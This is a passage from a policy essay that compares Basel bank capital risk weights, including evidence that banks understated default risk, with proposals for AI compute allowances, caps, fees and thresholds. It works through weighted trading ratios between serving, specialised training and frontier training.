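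Banks could also design products to qualify for lower capital requirements. Basel I required no capital for an unused promise to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks offered companies 364-day credit lines and renewed them.

Other boundaries were political. Dollar debt of the Turkish government had a weight of zero because Turkey belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Singapore was not a member, so its government's dollar debt had a weight of 100 per cent. Later standards dropped the OECD test, but European rules still gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero before 2012, when private holders had to accept a loss of more than half the bonds' face value.

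### Weights from the banks' own estimates

Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, let banks with approved models estimate risk loan by loan. A bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and, in the advanced version, the share of the loan it would then lose. The official formula turns these estimates into a weight:

weight = 12.5 × share lost in a default × (default rate in a very bad year − expected default rate) × maturity adjustment

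In the formula, the very bad year has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The formula subtracts the expected default rate because interest and provisions should cover ordinary losses. The factor of 12.5 is 1 divided by 8 per cent.

For a company with a 1 per cent chance of default, the formula puts the default rate in a very bad year at 14 per cent. Subtracting 1 per cent leaves 13 per cent, and if the bank would lose 45 per cent of a defaulted loan, the unexpected loss is 5.9 per cent. The adjustment for a maturity of two and a half years raises this to 7.4 per cent, so the weight is 92 per cent. Repeating the calculation for other companies shows how much the single weight of 100 per cent had concealed:

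| Estimated chance of default in a year | Weight | Capital for a $1 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% | $15,700 |
| 0.5% | 70% | $55,700 |
| 1% | 92% | $73,900 |
| 2% | 115% | $91,900 |
| 5% | 150% | $119,900 |

These weights are damage-based in that they are meant to estimate how much each loan could lose when many loans go bad together. But the formula gives a loan the same weight whatever else the bank holds, so the hundredth loan to farmers in one valley needs no more capital than the first. Supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately.

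The table also shows that a bank can reduce its required capital by a fifth by reporting a 1 per cent chance of default when the true figure is 2 per cent. Supervisors compare estimates with actual defaults, but defaults are rare. If a bank has 100 independent borrowers that each have a 2 per cent chance of default, there is a 40 per cent chance that no more than one will default in a given year, which fits an estimate of 1 per cent very well. Real borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so even several years with few defaults are weak evidence that a low estimate is correct.

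### Low estimates in Germany

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between models and fixed weights. Banks that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so for several years a company could have a loan with a model-based weight from one bank and a loan with a fixed weight from another. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses loan records from the German central bank to study the change. It finds that banks systematically underreported risk, and more so when they had more to gain.

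A 2014 draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. For a company loan with a reported default probability of 1 per cent, an underestimate of that size would leave the bank with 13 to 20 per cent less capital than the formula requires. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than other loans, although their risk weights were significantly lower.

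Models built in good faith might have missed some of these defaults, because the reform began just before a financial crisis and banks had data from calmer years. But the draft also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based approach. Their loan officers apparently recognised a risk that did not show up in the figures reported to the regulator. This is hard to explain as an honest forecasting error, which would have affected interest rates too.

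Behn and colleagues also found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A model that a supervisor will approve is expensive to build, which is easier to justify for a bank with more loans to use it on. Small banks kept the fixed weights, so they had to hold more capital against each loan while competing for the same borrowers.

### One borrower, several estimates

Banks often share a very large corporate loan by forming a syndicate. They lend to the same borrower under the same contract, but each reports its own estimate of the chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

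Controlling for permanent differences between banks did not remove the pattern, so it does not arise just because some banks always use optimistic models. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder for an outsider to challenge. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests they contained less information about borrowers.

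In a 2014 version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the difference in estimated default probability reached one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. That equals the difference between the 1 and 2 per cent rows in the table.

The German study compares banks' estimates with actual defaults, so it can show which estimates were right, unlike the syndicate comparison. But it has to account for differences between the loans that banks make under each approach. Although the two methods have different weaknesses, both suggest that banks bias their estimates when those estimates affect how much capital they must hold.

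Some disagreement between banks has innocent causes. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential supervisory data in *Banking on Disagreement* to measure how far syndicate members' estimates for the same loan differed. They link the differences to credit models and private information as well as to incentives. For example, a bank that handles the borrower's current account may see trouble before the others do. A supervisor who forced every bank to report the same number would lose that information.

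### The case for models

Fixed weights penalise banks for holding very safe assets within a class. The German study's own summary for the Cato Institute, also called *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, says that model-based weights remove this distortion. In the table, lending to the safest company requires less than a fifth of the capital that Basel I required.

Banks appear to respond to risk weights as intended. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* used the German credit register and found that lending was more sensitive to estimated default risk at banks with model-based weights than at banks that kept the traditional approach. A model that ranks borrowers correctly can therefore steer credit towards the safer ones even if it understates everyone's risk.

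Some banks understate their risk weights more than others, so regulators cannot correct the bias by raising the 8 per cent requirement for all banks. A higher requirement would penalise banks that estimate honestly and still leave too little capital at those that understate most, which, according to Plosser and Santos's evidence, are the ones with the least capital to begin with. Raising the requirement would work if every bank understated its weights by the same proportion, since only the proportions between weights affect the choice between loans.

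### A floor under the total

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far models can reduce a bank's total. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights, and must use at least 72.5 per cent of the second figure:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (total using models) and (72.5% × total using standard weights)

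Suppose a bank's company loans come to $100 billion under the standard weights and $60 billion under its models. The floor raises the figure the bank must use from $60 billion to $72.5 billion, and its capital requirement from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. If the models gave $80 billion, the floor would have no effect.

When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank can't reduce it by lowering its risk estimates, and it gains nothing from making them accurate. Another $1 million loan to a company with a standard weight of 100 per cent adds $58,000 to the requirement, whether the chance of default is 0.05 per cent or 5 per cent. Under the models alone, the safer loan would have added $15,700 and the riskier one $119,900. The bank therefore has the same reason to prefer the riskier borrower as banks had under Basel I, at least until its riskier lending pushes the model total above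 the floor.

The floor also applies only to the total. A bank can keep very low estimates for some loans if its models give others weights close to or above the standard ones. To limit this, the committee set minimum values for some individual estimates and stopped banks from using the advanced models for loans to large companies.

### Adoption in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 per cent in 2025. It is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may calculate the floor for an unrated company using a weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 if their own models put its yearly chance of default at 0.5 per cent or less. The floor was supposed to check the banks' estimates, but this exception makes it partly depend on them. At the 72.5 per cent level, an estimate just below the threshold reduces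 the capital that the floor requires for a $1 million loan from $58,000 to $37,700.

Policymakers are already considering changes. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares the options and finds that making the transitional relief permanent would reduce capital requirements the most by 2033, while changing the treatment of market risk would help some banks and hurt others.

Britain plans to start phasing in the floor on 1 January 2027 and apply it in full in 2030, as part of a package called Basel 3.1. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that Barclays faces an increase in risk-weighted assets that could erode the relief it gets from a separate, bank-specific requirement, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice.

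The United States has had a stricter rule for its largest banks, which must calculate their requirements with both models and standard weights and meet the stricter result. This amounts to a floor of 100 per cent, so models can raise a bank's requirement but cannot take it below the standard one. In 2023 the agencies proposed a new standardised method. They also proposed a floor of 72.5 per cent for requirements that still relied on models, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes.

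The agencies dropped that plan in March 2026 and proposed to stop using banks' models for credit risk. The largest banks would use a single set of official weights that varied with the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value, a household's repayment history and a company's assessed creditworthiness. Banks would still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, and the proposal would not apply the output floor to those models, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. With more official classes, banks would have less room to pick the riskiest borrower within each one. But American law has discouraged regulators from relying on rating agencies since 2010, so a bank would probably still do much of the assessment of a company's creditworthiness itself.

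For other banks, the agencies would cut the company weight from 100 to 95 per cent, and they would replace the flat mortgage weight for banks of all sizes. Besides addressing risk, they want to support credit to households and give lenders less reason to move business outside the regulated banking sector, according to Mondaq. Weights apply only to banks, so a weight that is too high can push risky lending to firms that face no such requirement. The agencies expect the proposals to reduce requirements for the highest-quality capital by 2.4 per cent at the largest banks and by nearly 8 per cent at banks with less than $100 billion of assets.

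The American rules were not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

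## Compute allowances: the proposals and the weights already in rules

No government has issued compute allowances. A few people have proposed caps, shares or fees for compute, mostly in 2026. One proposal would weight compute by risk, roughly as banks weight loans. Some laws and export rules also count computation, and their numbers can look like exchange rates between uses.

American exchanges are preparing a market in compute futures, which is easy to confuse with a market in allowances. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group (2026), which runs several large exchanges, announced two contracts based on the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 AI chips. Each contract covers a month's rent. Suppose a company plans to rent an H100 for the 730 hours of a month and buys a contract at $2 an hour. If the rent rises to $3, the company pays $730 more for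 the chip and receives $730 on the contract.

The contract protects the company's budget but does not limit how much computing anyone does, and a company without a contract can still rent the chip. Under an allowance scheme, the company would have to surrender allowances for the operations it ran, in addition to renting the chip.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these exchanges. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC doubts that compute is uniform enough yet for a futures market, because rental prices vary with the provider, the region and the terms, and most deals are private. Allowances would not have that problem, since a law can define an allowance as a number of operations, but that definition would not make all operations equally harmful.

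Futures are not trading on American exchanges either. CME Group planned to start on 5 October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have approval by then. In August the CFTC told exchanges not to list such contracts until it had finished taking comments, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*. Two of the applicants, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026). Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026) reports that some related contracts already trade offshore.

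If both of CME's contracts start trading, the B200's rent divided by the H100's will be a public, price-based exchange rate between the two chips, much like Iceland's cod equivalents. It will measure how much more renters will pay for one chip than the other, whatever they use it for.

### A risk multiplier for each developer

The proposal closest to a trading ratio comes from Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and other signs of capability, and cap the compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits, and could trade them. Independent evaluations would inform a multiplier for each developer:

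permits required = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values for the multipliers, but if they were 0.5 for careful developers and 2 for careless ones, the trading ratio would be four when a careless developer bought from a careful one.

Christoph wants the multiplier to make safety a way for companies to cut costs rather than a public-relations claim. If permits for 10²⁵ operations each sell for $1 million, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs 60 permits at a multiplier of 1.2 and 40 at 0.8. It would therefore spend up to $20 million on the safeguards that evaluators reward. How much safety that buys depends on how well the multiplier tracks risk.

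The multiplier also means that the scheme would cap risk-weighted compute, so the raw total would depend on the evaluations. With 100 permits, developers could train with 200 units of compute if they all had a multiplier of 0.5, but only 50 if they all had a multiplier of 2. This difference is right if a multiplier of 0.5 means half the harm per operation. If evaluators set every multiplier a fifth too low, developers could run 25 per cent more compute than the regulator intended.

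Christoph compares the scheme to bank capital requirements, which also have to be measurable but hard to game. The comparison is fair, and the evidence from banks supports using outside evaluators, since German banks that estimated their own risks tended to underestimate them. However, Christoph does not say who would choose or pay the evaluators, and an evaluator who depends on a developer for future work also has a reason to be generous.

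Timing is another difficulty, because evaluators can test a model only once a partly trained version exists, and by then the developer has already used much of the compute. The regulator could base the multiplier on the developer's previous models, but they may be a poor guide to a more capable one. Or it could set the multiplier after the run, but then the developer might owe twice the permits it had planned for.

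It also matters whether the multiplier is assigned to the developer or to each training run. Christoph mostly describes a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. On that basis, a company with excellent security would have a low multiplier for every model it trained, including one designed to help with dangerous biology, unless the evaluators also considered the purpose of each run.

Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. The regulator would rely on random audits and rising penalties rather than watch every run. Christoph concludes from carbon markets and banking that imperfect pricing still does better than no pricing. That may well be true, but most of the benefit could come from the cap, as it did with sulfur dioxide.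 In that case, a badly estimated multiplier would add little.

### A cap on inference only

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cap inference for consumers and leave training uncapped, the reverse of Christoph's coverage. They think a cap on all AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They aim to save energy and help academics and small companies compete, and they do not weight any use by its risk.

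Each company above a certain size would receive free allowances, which it could use, save or sell. The allocation follows a formula from existing carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company has been running, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is an official figure for the energy an operation should take. The assistance factor is normally one, but the government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

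Allowances cover power, so the number of operations a company can run depends on its own efficiency:

operations permitted = allowances / energy the company uses per operation

A company that has been running 100 units of operations and uses 20 per cent less energy than the benchmark receives enough allowances for 125, while one that uses 25 per cent more receives enough for 80. If the efficient company sells to the inefficient one, it gives up 1.25/0.8, or 1.56, operations for each one the buyer gains. This is a trading ratio, though Bornstein and Bedi do not present it as one, and it is damage-based if energy use is the only damage that counts.

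They expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which would reduce the total number of operations. Their formulas do not quite support that reduction. If every company halves its energy per operation and the government halves the benchmark, each company can run as many operations as before. Energy use falls, but the number of operations falls only if the benchmark is stricter than the average company's performance or the government cuts allocations another way.

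Bornstein and Bedi also model a company's choice. A company using x operations loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance, where k is a positive number, and pays a for each operation. Without any scheme it minimises the sum of the two, which gives

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With tradable allowances at a price of b per operation, each operation costs the company a + b, because it could have sold the allowance. The best choice becomes

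x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 7.07, or by 29 per cent. If it has allowances for 10 units, it sells the 2.93 it doesn't use, and its total loss falls from 0.200 to 0.183. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that the scheme provably reduces computation and can leave companies better off.

The result holds for a given price, but every seller needs a buyer. If all companies were like this one and each had allowances for 10 units, they would all want to sell, the price would fall to zero, and they would go back to using 10 units. With allowances for 8 units each, the price would be about 0.0056 and every company would be held to 8 units, but each company's loss would rise to 0.205. In this model, sellers can gain from the scheme but companies as a group cannot, since one company's income from allowances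 is another's expense. The reduction in use comes from setting total allowances below what companies would otherwise use.

The assistance factor changes how many allowances a company receives, but that number does not appear in the formula for x, so the factor is not a risk weight. A company with a low factor would be poorer but would still run the same operations. To discourage a risky use, a regulator has to raise that use's weight, as Christoph's multiplier does.

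### What happens to the use left out

A scheme that leaves out a use in effect gives it a weight of zero, as Christoph's does with inference and Bornstein and Bedi's does with training. Neither omission is small, since Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's queries took around 10²⁷ operations a year, about as many as training a leading model.

Companies can also partly substitute inference for training, or training for inference. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step, performed better when it had more computing time to answer. A developer short of training allowances could therefore use more compute for inference and recover some of the lost capability, and one short of inference allowances could use more compute to train a smaller model that needs less compute to run. This resembles the banks' purchases of zero-weighted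 government debt, except that here the exempt activity may produce the capability the regulator wanted to limit.

Inference within a company raises the same question. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal covers only use by consumers, so a company could run thousands of copies of a model for its own research without surrendering any allowances.

### Fixed shares and no exchange

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, focuses on that internal research. The project, which forecasts AI development, wants to delay the point at which AI systems speed up AI research. It suggests that the government make leading companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The figures are examples, and the project calls its ideas tentative.

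These shares amount to separate caps with no rate of exchange between them. A company that wants to use 8 per cent of its compute to improve its models cannot buy the unused part of a rival's 5 per cent. Companies could donate compute to outside safety nonprofits and count it towards the 25 per cent, which is the nearest thing to a transfer.

The caps are shares of a company's compute, so they grow with the company. If it has 100 units of compute, it may use 5 to improve its models, and if it builds more data centres and reaches 300, it may use 15. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would keep measuring the models' capabilities, and the government would change the shares if progress was too fast. The strictest version, a stopgap, reserves all compute for customers, which stops training altogether.

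Bornstein and Bedi would cap the compute used to serve customers. They count its energy consumption and the market power behind it as harm, while the AI Futures Project treats it as a fairly safe way to use compute that might otherwise go into building more powerful systems. Someone who adopted both views would have to decide how much electricity use to accept in exchange for slower development before setting a weight for inference.

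To enforce the shares, auditors must know what each computation is for. The AI Futures Project would give them the same access as privileged employees. Computation that serves customers is easier to audit, though a company could cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data using the company's own models and then buying the data back. The project would therefore bar companies from buying data generated by outside AI and from training on what customers send.

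Safety research is harder to classify, because much of it also makes models more useful. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and then have to share the findings with its competitors. However, a company may also avoid testing its newest methods if publishing the results would reveal them. The project suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent, letting companies withhold some details such as a model's design, and raising the share once the system works.

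To predict the effect of the shares, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on capabilities. On that assumption, one unit of capabilities research speeds up progress as much as five units of published safety research. A market in allowances could use 5:1 as a trading ratio between the two, but the figure is a modelling assumption, not a measurement, and the project does not propose such a trade.

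The project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. Unlike compute shares, this would reward safeguards. But the project warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would be harder for a government to abuse because it treats all companies alike. Christoph's multiplier would be open to both problems, because it also makes a company's costs depend on an assessor's judgement.

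### A fee that depends on the data

Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training in a report for an AI governance hackathon, which they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted to make very large general models expensive without burdening narrow ones, such as a program that detects skin cancer. In its simplest form, their fee is

fee = rate for the type of data × parameters × bytes of new training data

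For a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on 45 trillion bytes of text, a fee of $1 billion implies a rate of about $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter per byte. At the same rate, the fee for a model with a million parameters trained on 10 billion bytes would be $1.27. The proposal would also exempt small models through a threshold.

Engineers commonly estimate the compute for training a language model as six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text). The fee is therefore close to a tax on training compute, with a different rate for each type of data.

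In their worked example, Sammet and Wale say that images should have a lower rate than text because they take up more bytes. That converts units, like counting a pound as 0.45 kilograms, and does not show whether a model trained on images is less dangerous. They also want the rates updated to reflect progress towards general AI, but they do not explain how to compare the danger of one type of data with another.

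Their reasons for a linear fee also apply to allowances. A company that trains in ten small steps pays the same as one that trains in a single large step, so it gains nothing by splitting the work. A linear fee is also less sensitive than a steep one to errors in experts' estimates. If models need half as many parameters as experts thought to reach some dangerous ability, a linear fee of $1 trillion falls to $500 billion, which still prevents anyone from training such a model, whereas a steeply rising fee might fall by a factor of a million.

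A comment on the proposal questions the comparison with carbon taxes. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so each can pay in proportion to what they emit. The harm from training runs may not add up this way. The first model that can design a weapon may create most of the danger, and the next ten built with the same compute may add much less. If so, any constant weight per operation would be wrong, even for runs on identical data.

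### Weights set at the factory

A regulator could avoid monitoring how people use chips by limiting what the chips can do. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would control AI chips through registration and inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that phones and laptops are poor at training AI, but that the plan estimates 5 to 10 per cent of those now in the world, linked together, could train one leading model. If the number of devices doubled, half that share would be enough.

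The plan would leave consumer chips alone unless production seemed likely to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments might then introduce cap and trade for ordinary consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. If they did both, the cap would not apply to redesigned chips.

Redesigned chips thus have a weight of zero, and ordinary chips have a weight of one. An official can check the weight by looking at the chip's design, without knowing who bought it or why. But an ordinary laptop in a school counts as much as one in an illicit training network. The scheme also depends on the redesign working, since the cap would not cover a redesigned chip that someone later found a way to use for training.

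### Import caps and the conversion between chips

The closest any government has come to a compute cap was a limit on chips. The United States published its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. According to Rhodium Group, it divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import advanced AI chips without limit, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and everyone else could import them only under caps and conditions. Large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

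In effect, a chip had a weight of zero in the first group, one in the middle group, and infinity in China. But the caps were not allowances, because a country could not sell the unused part of its cap to another.

The rule counted chips in units of total processing performance. This is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it 15,824 units. The older A100 has 4,992, so one H100 used up as much of a cap as 3.2 A100s. The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

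This converts between types of chip but does not distinguish between uses. Rhodium Group infers that the framework was partly meant to keep the training of large models in the United States and trusted countries. But a chip running a hospital's chatbot counted as much as the same chip in a training cluster.

Even the conversion between chips is right only for some uses. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier American controls, and its processing performance is rated at 2,368 units, 15 per cent of the H100's. But inference often depends less on how fast a chip does arithmetic than on how fast it reads its memory, and the H20 reads about 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. A regulator counting processing performance would treat one H100 as equal to almost seven H20s, although the fair rate for inference limited by memory speed is closer to one for one.

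The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, just before companies had to comply with most of it. Rhodium Group had already warned that the caps could become obsolete as AI systems changed.

A Commerce Department rule from January 2026 set a different kind of quantity limit. It let exporters apply to sell some more powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, with conditions that included checks on customers and testing by an outside laboratory. An exporter could ship at most half as much of a product to China as to American customers, measured by processing performance. American customers give up nothing under this limit, and the permitted exports grow whenever American sales do, so the two-to-one figure is not a trading ratio, though it resembles one.

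### What the thresholds measure

Some rules do treat uses differently. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above a certain size, and set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a threshold for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines added another.

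| Rule | Operations used in training | Consequence of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US order, most models | 10²⁶ | Report to the government |
| US order, mainly biological sequence data | 10²³ | Report to the government |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |
| EU guidelines, models that generate text, speech, images or video | 10²³ | Indication that the model is general-purpose, with duties such as documentation |

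The two American thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Using 1,000 as a weight would assume that the government considered an operation on biological data 1,000 times as harmful as any other. With that weight, a laboratory would need as many allowances for a biological model of 10²³ operations as another company would need for a general model of 10²⁶.

The order does not support this reading. It contained no estimate of the harm from either kind of run, and its thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better ones. A reporting threshold marks the size at which officials want information, and the right size depends on how large existing models are and how many reports officials can handle, as well as on danger. Biological models use far less compute than the largest language models, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed nearly all of them, however dangerous they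 were.

A compute threshold depends heavily on the duty attached to it. Under the American order, using 10²³ operations to train a model on biological data triggered a reporting requirement because of possible danger. The European guidelines use the same number only to help identify general-purpose models, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk starting at 100 times as much compute. The Act applies that higher threshold to all types of data, which would imply a ratio of one between them if thresholds were weights.

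A threshold also creates different incentives from a weight. Once a laboratory had to report a biological run, doubling the run from 10²³ to 2 × 10²³ operations required no second report. With a weight of 1,000, the same increase would require allowances for another 10²⁶ operations. Just below the threshold, a small increase brings a new duty, so a developer may stop short of the threshold or split its work.

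Even if officials had chosen the two thresholds to mark equal danger, 1,000 would be the ratio of average harm per operation at those two sizes. A trading ratio must compare the harm from one more operation in each model. The two ratios are equal only if a 1% increase in compute raises harm by the same percentage for both kinds of model. Suppose harm is proportional to compute for a general model and to the square root of compute for a biological model. If the two models do equal harm at their thresholds, one more operation there does 500 times as much harm in the biological model. If the biological model grows to 10²⁴ operations and the general one stays at 10²⁶, the ratio falls to 158.

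## Setting exchange rates between uses of compute

A regulator who wanted true trading ratios for compute would have to assign a weight to each use. The weights in this example are illustrative, because nobody has estimated real ones. Serving an existing model to customers has a weight of 1. Training a small specialised model, such as one that reads X-rays, has a weight of 2. Frontier training, which produces the most capable general models, has a weight of 20.

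A unit of compute here is a fixed number of operations. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. One unit of expected harm is the amount expected from using one unit of compute for serving.

### A hundred units or five

Companies start with 1,000 units of serving, 100 of specialised training and 50 of frontier training. One of them then cuts its serving by 100 units and sells the 100 allowances this frees to a frontier developer. Under one-to-one trading, the buyer can run 100 more units of frontier training. Under the weights, each unit of frontier training takes 20 allowances, so the buyer can run only 5 more.

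| | Serving | Specialised training | Frontier training | Total compute | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 1,150 | 2,200 |
| After a one-to-one sale | 900 | 100 | 150 | 1,150 | 4,100 |
| After a sale under the weights | 900 | 100 | 55 | 1,055 | 2,200 |

The one-to-one sale stays within the cap of 1,150 units but nearly doubles expected harm. If further sales moved every allowance into frontier training, expected harm would rise to 23,000. To keep one-to-one trading and hold expected harm to 2,200 however companies used their allowances, a regulator would have to cut the cap to 110 units, less than a tenth of what companies use now.

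Under the weights, the cap is 2,200 allowances and harm stays at 2,200, but total compute can range from 110 units if it all goes to frontier training to 2,200 units if it all goes to serving. A frontier developer will buy only if one more unit of training is worth more to it than 20 units of serving are worth to the seller.

### When one large run does more harm than ten small ones

A fixed weight is accurate only if harm is proportional to compute. If harm grows with the square of a training run's size, ten runs of 1 unit do 10 units of harm in total and one run of 10 units does 100, but both would need the same number of allowances under a fixed weight.

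The regulator could instead charge each model the square of the compute spent on it. Allowances would still trade freely, and their total would still cap harm, but the weight of a unit would depend on what the developer had already spent:

allowances for more training = (compute already spent + new compute)² − (compute already spent)²

The first unit of compute used on a new model then requires 1 allowance, and the tenth requires 19 (10² − 9²). Without a record of past use, a developer could declare one run of 10 units as ten runs of 1 and surrender 10 allowances instead of 100.

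Such a record is hard to keep because developers train a model in stages. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, gives a model its general abilities, and post-training refines them. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar figure. Under the square rule, adding 1 unit of compute to a model that has already taken 100 requires 201 allowances, whereas the first unit on a new model requires 1. A hospital that adapted a freely available model would owe the higher amount.

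Even 201 could be far too low. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If harm followed the square of that effective compute, a fivefold gain would multiply harm by 25, while the developer's total bill would rise by 2 per cent. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of legal thresholds, partly because outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and regulators could not keep re-measuring it. That omission is reasonable for a threshold used only to decide where officials should look, but it would be a serious gap in a price.

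A developer can also keep compute off a model's record through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers. The small model's record starts at zero compute, although the model gains much of the large one's ability.

The square rule is only an assumption, and harm could instead grow more slowly than a run's size. If harm grew with the square root of size, one run of 10 units would do about 3.2 units of harm and ten runs of 1 unit would do 10, so the regulator should favour large runs. If a model becomes dangerous only once it passes some level of ability, almost all the harm comes from the few operations that take it past that level, and no smooth schedule of weights would fit.

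### When one use supplies another

The weights are also set as if the three uses were separate, but a developer can use a finished model to write training data for the next one. Suppose a developer could build equally dangerous models in two ways. Direct training takes 10 units of frontier compute, which require 200 allowances. The other route uses 30 units of inference to generate better data and then 4 units of frontier training, which together require 30 + 80, or 110 allowances. The second route therefore needs 90 fewer allowances for the same danger. Both routes would need the same number if inference had a weight of 4 instead of 1.

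Ordinary serving should still have a weight of 1, so the regulator has to know what happens to the output. The regulator could wait until the data enters a training run to charge the extra 3 allowances per unit. The EU AI Act offers a partial precedent, since its preamble counts generating synthetic data towards a model's training compute, as Heim and Koessler note.

Charging for data does not work if inference speeds up research in other ways. A model that designs better training methods produces no data to charge for, and its discoveries make every later operation more productive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers how using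 much more inference within training could affect AI development. The possible effects range from renewed progress through larger pre-training to a form of self-improvement in which each model helps train a better one.

The three uses also leave out much of what AI companies do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, many of them small. If the regulator counted experiments as specialised training, developers could do most of their frontier research at a weight of 2. If it gave all experiments a weight of 20, a university's test of a minor idea would be weighted the same as frontier training.

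### How well compute predicts danger

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best first filter for finding risky models, because regulators can measure it early and cheaply. They also called it a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk, and advised against using it alone to decide what safeguards a developer needs. A weight would depend on that proxy much more than a filter does.

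More recent evidence suggests that compute predicts general ability well among the best models but less well among others. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models, released from October 2022 to March 2025, on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but 32 per cent of the variation across all models. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

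If harm per operation varied by as much around a weight of 20, the true weights would run from about 3 to 128. The 5 units of frontier training in the example would then do between 16 and 640 units of harm, and the trade would avoid 100 units in serving. The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Developers would also know better than the regulator which of their models were efficient.

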